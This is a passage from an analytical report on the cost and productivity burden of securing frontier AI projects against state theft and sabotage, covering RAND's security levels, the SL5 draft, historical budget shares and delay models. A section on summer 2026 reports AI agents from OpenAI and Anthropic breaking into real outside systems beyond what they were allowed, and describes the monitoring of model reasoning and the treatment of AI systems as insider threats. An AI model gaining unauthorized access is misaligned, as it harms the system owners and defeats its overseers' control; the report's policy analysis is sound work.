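The second and third rows mostly describe losses suffered by outsiders. Those losses matter to a government deciding whether to make a whole industry secret, but a company that hides its methods from competitors already imposes most of them. The first row describes firms that lost their patents and markets, which is a different problem from compartmentalization. The KGB figure comes from inside an organization, but it counts files in an office that did no research.

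None of these figures can be used directly to estimate another project's productivity loss. The two closest are the 5 percent of working time spent handling documents, which depends on an assumed five minutes an item, and the contractors' result in Gross, which is consistent with anything from no harm to a modest loss. Neither measures the effect on researchers in closed groups who never learn what other groups have found. Measuring that would require comparing similar teams doing similar research with and without compartments.

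## What would protecting a frontier AI project from a state require, and what do companies spend now?

An AI project needs several kinds of protection at once to withstand a state, because hacking is only one way a state could break in. RAND's five security levels describe how much protection is needed against each class of attacker, and the SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues covers the top level in more detail. Neither document estimates what the measures would cost, and AI companies have disclosed little about what they spend on security.

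### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should usually stop, then lists a minimum set of measures. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually defeat | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard cloud services, multi-factor authentication | Not specified |
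| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, security reviews by outsiders | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight control of who can use the weights, an insider threat program | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, integrity tests of employees | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights, personal protection for key staff | Eight |

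If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, two layers would let through 25 percent, four would let through 6 percent and eight would let through 0.4 percent. In practice, an employee with broad access or a flaw in software that several layers share can defeat more than one layer at once. Eight layers are worth their cost only if the company keeps them separate, for example by using a different supplier for each.

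RAND's list of SL3 measures eventually includes Level 3 of the Pentagon's certification program, which the Pentagon expected to cost a larger company $21.1 million up front and $4.1 million a year. Those estimates exclude AI-specific measures, such as software that lets researchers use a model's weights without being able to copy them.

SL4 requires a company to build its most critical protections into specialized hardware, because RAND does not trust software or general-purpose machines with them. RAND warned that this level would take "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below. At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. To protect those copies, RAND recommended developing a new device modeled on the sealed boxes that banks use to apply secret cryptographic keys without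 revealing them. The device would run the model and release only its answers.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues would put the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated computing clusters that are each housed in a single building. The enclaves sit within a wider network that has no connection to the internet, though encrypted lines can link its sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Researchers work on the wider network and send code into the enclaves only after testing and signing it. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

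The main defense against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a model with 2 terabytes of weights would take about 231 days, even if nobody noticed. The same limit would allow roughly 2 billion tokens of text a day, at about four bytes per token, or word fragment. That would be plenty for a research staff but a small fraction of what a popular chatbot produces. If the weights were twice as large, the company could double the limit without making theft any faster.

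RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were very effective and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. The limit also restricts training, because under the draft, enclaves in different cities could exchange large amounts of data only by moving encrypted drives. That might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

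Thiergart and colleagues don't discuss economies of scale, so the third column of the table below is an inference from how each measure works.

| Area | What the draft requires | Cost per unit as the project grows | Government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, entry through double doors, fast alarm response | Falls for guards, gates and walls; steady for shielded racks | Possibly, to certify the buildings |
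| Hardware | Chips that protect their contents even from the computers hosting them | Falls for design and testing; steady for any loss of chip speed | None specified |
| Networks | No internet; two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | Falls at existing sites; each new link adds a cost | Preferable, for access to the NSA's own certified encryption devices |
| Staff | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring, two people for critical operations | Roughly steady per person | Possibly essential, for background checks |
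| Suppliers and data | Inspection of parts, checks on suppliers, screening of outside data | Falls for inspection; steady for screening | Useful for some parts, through trusted chip factories |

Walls cost less per machine in a larger hall, because a square hall with four times the floor area needs only twice the length of wall. Testing also gets cheaper per chip as orders grow, because the number of chips a company needs to test hardly depends on how many it buys. If someone had tampered with 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, whether the company had bought 10,000 or a million. Sampling offers little protection against an attacker who alters only a handful of chips and knows where they will go.

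The rules for the protected rooms impose some costs that are fixed and others that rise with headcount. Only staff in the top tier may enter without an escort, and at least two must be present. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 8.4 employees working forty hours a week, however many machines the room holds. The company must also vet everyone, repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months depending on the tier, and monitor staff in between, which costs more as headcount grows. Security therefore takes a smaller share of the total budget if spending on computing grows faster than the staff.

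Chip designers have to include the security features before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of the protection.

The background checks are the clearest case for government help, because a private employer can use only records it can lawfully get. The draft lists classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers as possible ways for the government to take part. Government involvement would probably bring its own delays, given the 243-day average for contractors' Top Secret clearances.

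The draft counts AI research among the assets to protect, but a data limit can't stop someone from passing on an idea short enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to such ideas. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and makes compartmentalization the central defense. At its top two security levels, a company might need isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

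### Protecting a project from sabotage

Under the SL5 draft, companies would first send all outside data to a physically separate holding area, because a limit on outgoing data doesn't keep poisoned data out. Automated systems would screen the data there, and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They therefore want companies to record which version of the screening software checked each item, so that the companies can rescan old data when the software improves.

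Hardware needs similar care, because an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every protection that depends on that chip. The management systems that control thousands of servers at once are another target. In an analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that a breach of these systems can spread across a whole training cluster. It adds that data center standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, while most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside.

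The draft is less developed on power and cooling. Its rules on electricity are meant to stop spies from reading a computer's activity through the power line. How to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share is still an open question. This first version covers only measures that take years to plan, so later versions may add more detail.

Developers save copies of a training run, so in a power cut they lose only the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. A corrupted run can do more damage because, unlike a power cut, it may go unnoticed for months. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that covert sabotage could gradually make a project underperform and use up its resources. She thought even a short setback could be permanent if it came when AI systems had begun to automate AI research. That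 depends on a contested forecast of how fast such research would go, but it explains why the draft covers more than theft.

### What a hardened data center costs

The closest thing to a public price for SL5 is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who led RAND's study of the five levels. Nevo proposes that the American government build and own full-scale SL5 data centers, which private partners would help run, as they do at the national laboratories. Small pilot sites that run models without training them would come first. Nevo says full-scale construction would cost "tens of billions" of dollars.

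That estimate has no breakdown, and the largest ordinary data centers also cost tens of billions when filled with AI chips. The extra cost of security could therefore be anywhere from a few percent of the total to most of it.

Cloud computing gives a rough comparison for a much lower level of protection than SL5. Amazon has long charged about a quarter more for a common type of server in its GovCloud regions than in its cheapest ordinary American regions. GovCloud handles sensitive but mostly unclassified government work, and American citizens run it from American soil. Amazon's public price list leaves out the regions it operates for Secret and Top Secret work. The GovCloud markup is not a good estimate of the premium for SL5, partly because it reflects smaller scale and customers with few alternatives as well as the cost of security.

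### What AI companies have disclosed

The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, which wrote in May 2024 that about 8 percent of its employees worked in security or related areas. In its safety policy later that year, it estimated that protecting more dangerous models would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of staff. Both are several times the 1.4 percent suggested by Bank of America's figures, though the "related areas" included in the 8 percent may be a broad category. Both also measure staff, not spending.

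No comparable staffing figure is well known for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and none of the three companies is known to publish a security budget in dollars, though less prominent documents may contain such figures.

Companies say more about their security goals than about their spending. Anthropic lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the areas where it must improve quickly, and says many of its safety goals will need company-wide effort. Targets tied to a security level are harder to find. According to Nevo, who reviewed the companies' commitments from 2025, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy at the time made no concrete security commitment even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

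Nevo argues that companies spend less on security than the public would want, partly because they bear only some of the harm from an attack and partly because a company that pays for strong security when its rivals don't falls behind them. The argument is plausible, but it would be easier to test if companies published their spending.

Progress through the levels seems to have been slow, judging from two accounts that were not audits. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The press report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 came more than a year later.

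### The cost of tightening security in a hurry

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to tighten their defenses quickly because their own models had broken into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's setup let the models reach the internet.

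OpenAI first stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on any task where the models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the other tasks one at a time. OpenAI said meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure.

OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its most advanced model, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the large run on August 28, about five and a half weeks later if that hold began on July 20, when the company traced the attack to its own agents. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

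The two-week pause lasted about 4 percent of a year, but OpenAI may have lost less than 4 percent of a year's progress. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the pause as covering training aimed at deployment. Other work continued, and staff could have used the time to prepare later runs.

Some of the new costs will continue. OpenAI now uses AI systems to check its models' reasoning for signs of theft or unauthorized access. The news site Forkast reported that this monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used for the model runs it supervises, which would be a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power.

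Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also cut the number of people with standing access to the weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, but the site reported that they moved during an earlier company-wide security push, so the transfer may not have been a response to the July incidents. If each engineer cost an assumed $500,000 a year, the transfer would have cost about $6 million a month, plus the value of the products they would otherwise have built.

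These episodes show what it takes to tighten security quickly around models that misbehave, but not what it would take to stop a state, because neither company had to vet its whole staff again, rebuild its offices or replace its chips. Still, Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against disobedient models to overlap substantially with defenses against states, and isolating code and restricting outgoing traffic serve both purposes. The delays are also a reason to build stronger systems before an emergency, since OpenAI's projects stood idle while engineers upgraded the systems they depended on.

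### Would SL5 be a large tax on progress?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 would be a poor investment if either group were right, so the case for it depends on a view between the two.

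Thiergart's 2025 talk gives some of the clearest reasons to expect a large burden, although she leads the effort to make SL5 possible. She said the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Clearances take too long, many key technical staff are not American citizens, and few engineers would move to a data center in the desert. She also left open whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5.

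Restricting access to the weights also causes delay. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was neither feasible nor justified. People who study a model's inner workings, or test ways of controlling it, often need closer access than other researchers, so strict limits could slow safety research more than product development.

Those who expect a smaller burden think better engineering can avoid much of it. RAND argued that restricted software for using the weights would ease the conflict, because most researchers need to run a model and few need to copy it. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could write and run experiments in confined parts of the wider network without full human review of each program, while the enclaves keep their stricter rules. They also expect a company close to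 automating AI research to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so isolation would cost it less than it would cost a company today.

A project that relied on AI researchers would lose less time to rules designed for people, such as those requiring clearances or work in windowless rooms. But if AI systems produce far more code than people do, human review at the boundary of the enclaves could become the main bottleneck. The draft also treats AI systems as possible insider threats, so they would need restrictions of their own.

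Nevo makes a narrower claim, that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't slow AI progress because companies could wait to use them. This is mostly right, since early work on chips and buildings takes some engineers' time and commits the company to certain designs but doesn't require any researcher to work under SL5 rules. The task force behind the SL5 draft has the same aim, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Neither plan shows how much slower research would be once a company switched to SL5.

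RAND, Nevo and Thiergart offer no percentage for the slowdown. Much of the disagreement may come from people picturing different projects. If a company protects only its weights, most employees could work much as they do now, apart from losing direct internet access on the protected network. If it also wants to keep its research ideas from a state, it would have to restrict meetings, travel and conversations between teams.

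## What do the historical figures imply for an AI project's cost and speed?

The older programs supply starting figures for what protection would cost an AI project.

| Reference class | Security share | Share of what | Adversary | Quality of evidence | Known slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | 0.6% to 2.9% | Total cost | Enemy spies and saboteurs | Weak: partial headcount, assumed wages | Szilard claimed 18 months, but his own dates don't support it |
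| US nuclear weapons program, fiscal 2026 | 6.1%, or 7.9% with cybersecurity | Weapons budget | Armed attackers, insiders, foreign spies | Good for spending | 2004 shutdown cost Los Alamos 6% to 18.5% of a year's spending |
| Power reactors, 2020s | 5% to 10% | Cost of generating electricity | Small armed group, not a state | Weak: assumed wages | None measured |
| Collateral programs, 1994 | 1% to 3% | Operating cost | Foreign intelligence services | Fair: surveys and budget reviews | New clearances take 197 to 243 days (2026) |
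| Unacknowledged programs, 1994 | 3% to 10% | Operating cost | Foreign intelligence services | Weak: contractors' and managers' accounts | No pattern: the F-117 was quick, the B-2 slow |
| Large banks, 2025 | 0.7% to 0.9% | Revenue | Criminals, some state hackers | Fair: surveys, executives' statements | None measured |

The share that the weapons program spent on security falls inside the range for unacknowledged programs, and both had to guard against foreign intelligence services. That makes 6 percent a fair middle case for an AI project and 10 percent a high one. Power reactors spend about as large a share to defend against a much weaker attacker, so a high share doesn't prove that a site could stop a state.

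The evidence on slowdown is thinner, because it mostly covers days lost to clearance waits and shutdowns.

### Why a share of the whole budget misleads

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. It had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million from July to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, as Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) also reports.

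Nearly $10 billion of that went to computing and infrastructure, according to *Our latest work* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending. Staff cost $1.71 billion, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Computing and infrastructure took about 57 percent of the total and staff about 10 percent. The remaining third includes fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models.

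At that pace Anthropic spends $70 billion a year with about 5,300 employees, or $13 million per employee. The American weapons program spends roughly $340,000 per worker. Applying a security percentage from the weapons program to Anthropic's whole budget would assume that security costs rise with every chip the company rents.

Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026. Its computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 329 percent higher than in the same period of 2025, so a security budget set as a fixed share of computing spending would have more than quadrupled, growing faster than the staff.

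The table applies three historical shares to Anthropic's costs at the third-quarter pace, first to the whole $70 billion and then to payroll and offices alone. Payroll and offices come to about $7.2 billion, assuming offices cost $75,000 a year per employee.

| Security share | Applied to the whole budget | Applied to payroll and offices | Second figure as a share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
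| 3% | $2.1 billion | $0.22 billion | 0.3% |
| 6% | $4.2 billion | $0.43 billion | 0.6% |
| 10% | $7.0 billion | $0.72 billion | 1.0% |

The lower figures are plausible because labor and facilities made up about 90 percent of what contractors billed for security, according to *Understanding Security Costs*. Anthropic's staffing also fits them. If 8 percent of its employees still worked in security and related areas, as in 2024, they would cost about $550 million a year at the average rate, or 0.8 percent of the whole budget.

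But the lower figures are probably too low. The old programs' percentages are shares of total operating cost, which included materials as well as wages. For the hypothetical contractor in the first section, whose payroll was 40 percent of its costs, 6 percent of operating cost equals 15 percent of payroll. Fifteen percent of Anthropic's payroll would be $1.0 billion. Company shares, however, inflate the estimates, because they made up about $1.1 billion of the quarter's staff costs, while the weapons laboratories pay their people in cash.

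Protecting the computing would also add to the cost. If shielded racks and slower, better-protected chips raised the computing bill by 5 percent, the project would pay an extra $2 billion a year, more than any of the payroll estimates. A 25 percent premium, like the one Amazon charges for its government cloud, would add $10 billion a year, or 14 percent of the budget. The size of this premium is unknown, and it affects the total more than whether security costs 6 or 10 percent of payroll.

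The mix of costs also varies between developers. Epoch AI broke down the accounts of two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, for parts of 2025. Computing took 57 percent of costs at Minimax and 62 percent at Z.ai, and staff took 15 and 23 percent, respectively. Security spending equal to a tenth of payroll would take up more than twice as large a share of Z.ai's budget as of Anthropic's.

### From a security bill to a delay

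The first section's formula for lost output also gives a delay, in a simple model that is the author's own. If a project has a fixed budget, a security share *s* and a productivity loss *d* (called *p* there), work that would have taken *T* months takes

*T* / ((1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*))

months. The table gives the extra months for a twelve-month project.

| Security share | *d* = 0 | *d* = 5% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 40% |
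|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 6% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 10.2 |

Raising the security share from 1 to 10 percent adds between one and two months, while raising the productivity loss from 5 to 40 percent adds more than seven months in every row.

A company can also offset *s* with extra money more easily than *d*. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It could add $4.2 billion for security without cutting research spending, though money can't always buy scarce chips quickly. Extra money helps much less when researchers aren't allowed to talk to each other.

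The evidence for *d* is poor. The 5 percent column matches the earlier estimate for logging secret documents, and the 20 percent column falls within the range for clearance waits in the example of a project that doubled its staff. No measurement supports the 40 percent column, which represents compartmentalization so strict that teams often duplicate each other's work or pursue ideas that colleagues have already ruled out.

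The assumption that output is proportional to spending also affects the answer. The next table recalculates the extra months for three cases under other assumptions.

| Assumption | *s* = 6%, *d* = 0 | *s* = 6%, *d* = 20% | *s* = 10%, *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output proportional to money and productivity | 0.8 | 4.0 | 10.2 |
| Output rises with the square root of money | 0.4 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Security money comes only from research, two-thirds of the budget | 1.2 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
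| Computing can partly replace lost staff effort | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The second row allows for diminishing returns, since the last dollar of a large research budget probably buys less than the first. The third row reflects bills that a commercial developer has to pay anyway. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Together these were a third of its costs.

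The last row makes the most difference. It gives staff effort a weight of 0.4 and computing a weight of 0.6, so output falls by about 9 percent when staff get 20 percent less done. The weights are invented, but they show that the delay could be half as long if experiments kept running while staff did security paperwork. The delay would be closer to the first row's if researchers had to interpret each result before anyone could choose the next experiment.

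### When is the delay worth accepting?

Suppose a project is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. Security measures that lower the chance of theft by *p* save *pL* months of lead on average. The delay they cause shortens the lead whether or not anyone attempts a theft, so the project should accept a delay of at most *pL* months.

With a twelve-month lead, if hardening cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent, *p* is 0.3 and the hardening is worth a delay of up to 3.6 months. On a twelve-month project with a 6 percent security share, it is worthwhile only if the productivity loss stays below about 18 percent. A 20 percent productivity loss would cause a delay of 4.0 months, which is slightly too long.

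If the hardening protects only the weights, a rival can still gain by stealing research ideas. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. A rival that learned which experiments had worked could avoid much of that spending.

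Suppose that protecting only the weights preserves the lead in two-thirds of the thefts it stops, because in the others the rival gets the ideas anyway. The lead saved falls from 3.6 months to 2.4. If the productivity loss is only 5 percent, the delay is 1.4 months, so the protection is worthwhile. Protecting the ideas as well would save another 1.2 months of lead but add 2.6 months of delay. These inputs are guesses, but a developer could make the same comparison with its own estimates before dividing its researchers into compartments.

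The same rule covers sabotage, with *L* as the length of the setback. Suppose a poisoned training run would set the project back six months, and better screening of data and chips would cut the chance of one from 25 to 10 percent. The screening would then save an expected 0.9 months. If it took 6 percent of the budget but didn't slow anyone's work, diverting that money would still delay the project by 0.8 months, so the screening would barely be worth doing.

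Measures that prevent both theft and sabotage are easier to justify. A single package of rules that produced both benefits would be worth about 4.5 months, enough to justify the 4.0-month delay that preventing theft alone did not quite justify. This sum is a slight overestimate, because a project that has already lost its lead to a thief has less left for a saboteur to damage.

The delay also grows with the project's length. A 6 percent share and a 20 percent productivity loss would delay a 24-month project by 7.9 months, though its lead might be worth no more. A project that applied the strict rules only for its last six months would lose 2.0 months. This supports the SL5 draft's plan to prepare the strict rules early and switch them on late, provided spies haven't already taken what they need.

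The break-even rule counts only months of lead. A government that also feared what a thief might do with a stolen model would accept a longer delay than the developer would. If the rival accepted the same restrictions and slowed down equally, the delay would not reduce the lead.

### The 37 percent rule

A company can make a similar calculation in dollars. In 2002 the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, *v* is the chance of a breach without extra spending, *ℓ* is the loss from a breach, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance of a breach after the firm spends *z*. The net benefit of the spending is

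(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *ℓ* − *z*

and the firm should stop at the point where another dollar of protection reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For the two families of function that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vℓ*, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains.

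The 37 percent comes from a case in which every extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The chance of a breach is *v* × e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works, and the best spending is ln(*kvℓ*)/*k*. Dividing by the expected loss gives ln(*x*)/*x*, with *x* = *kvℓ*. That ratio peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when *x* = e. If each extra dollar does proportionally less than the one before, the best spending is lower still. Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the limit holds for every function of this kind, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

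Under the limit, spending $4.2 billion a year on security would make sense for Anthropic only if it faced an expected loss of at least $11.4 billion a year, such as a 20 percent yearly chance of losing $57 billion. A $57 billion loss would be about 4 percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation that TechRadar reported Anthropic was seeking, so the spending could be reasonable even if the company ignored harm to everyone else.

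But delay would also cost the company money. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter. If that growth continued and depended on new models, running one month behind would cut revenue by about 12 percent, or $2.0 billion a quarter. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing in the first half of the year. At that rate, a year spent one month behind would cost about $5.4 billion, more than the visible security bill. To justify both costs, the expected loss would have to be about $26 billion. Delay would cost less if growth slowed, as Digitec expects.

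According to *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015), the model covers one asset and one period, counts only financial benefits, and leaves out information about attackers and the effects of connected systems. The model also assumes that a firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. An AI developer that a single theft could ruin should be willing to spend more than such a firm.

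The limit can fail when protection works only once it is complete. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 billion. A set of measures costing $6 billion would cut that expected loss to $1 billion, but would do nothing until all of them were in place. Buying the full set leaves the developer $3 billion better off, even though it costs 60 percent of the expected loss. Protection against a state may be partly like this, since an attacker with 38 possible routes can use any one left open.

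In the model, the best amount to spend can also be very small. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, the breach chance is *v* raised to a power that grows with spending. Spending enough to cut a 50 percent chance to 25 percent would cut a 99 percent chance only to about 98 percent, and halving the 99 percent chance would take about 68 times as much money. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that protecting such highly vulnerable information becomes extremely expensive. Moderate spending is therefore hard to justify for a company that believes, as some of RAND's experts did, that a determined state would almost certainly get in. Such a company would need to either make a very large effort or hold less that is worth stealing.

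### Retrofits, AI workers and adaptable enemies

Historical shares may understate security costs for an existing AI company, because adding protection to a running operation usually costs more than designing it in. The weapons laboratories already have fences and cleared staff, but an AI developer would have to change its buildings and habits while competing. Pausing work would also be expensive. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of computing spending, a two-week halt to research, training and internal use, which take at least 66 percent of its computing, would leave about $1 billion of computing idle.

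Payments would continue under many of the contracts during a halt. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments regardless of use, and some of its contracts run into the 2030s. It also uses four families of chips from different suppliers, so it might have to design and test some protections four times. A developer that wants shielded rooms in a data center should probably ask for them before it signs the lease. But building early is also risky, because the site may close before the protection is ready, as happened at Savannah River.

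AI workers could lower the cost, because many of the rules slow only people. Anthropic's model, Claude, made more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing. If AI systems did half of a project's work and the rules slowed only the human half, a 20 percent productivity loss would fall to about 10 percent. The delay on a twelve-month project with a 6 percent security share would then shrink from 4.0 months to 2.2.

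But code contributions are not the same as research, and human review could still be the bottleneck. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, all of it checks that the AI systems have to wait for, and security rules triple the time each check takes. The project would then take 20 percent longer, even though the rules didn't affect the other nine-tenths of the work. Monitoring the AI systems, as OpenAI now does, would also increase computing costs.

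An adversary that adapts would reduce the value of any security measure. In the theft example, if a state responded to the hardening with more people and better tools and so halved the reduction in risk, the acceptable delay would drop from 3.6 months to 1.8. But protection that eventually fails can still have value. If a state needs six more months to break in, the developer keeps its lead for those six months.

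The state might also steal from a different target, as North Korean hackers seem to have done when they turned from banks to cryptocurrency exchanges. If a second AI developer had a model almost as good but weaker security, the state could steal that one instead. The first developer's lead over the state would then shrink almost as much as if its own model had been stolen.
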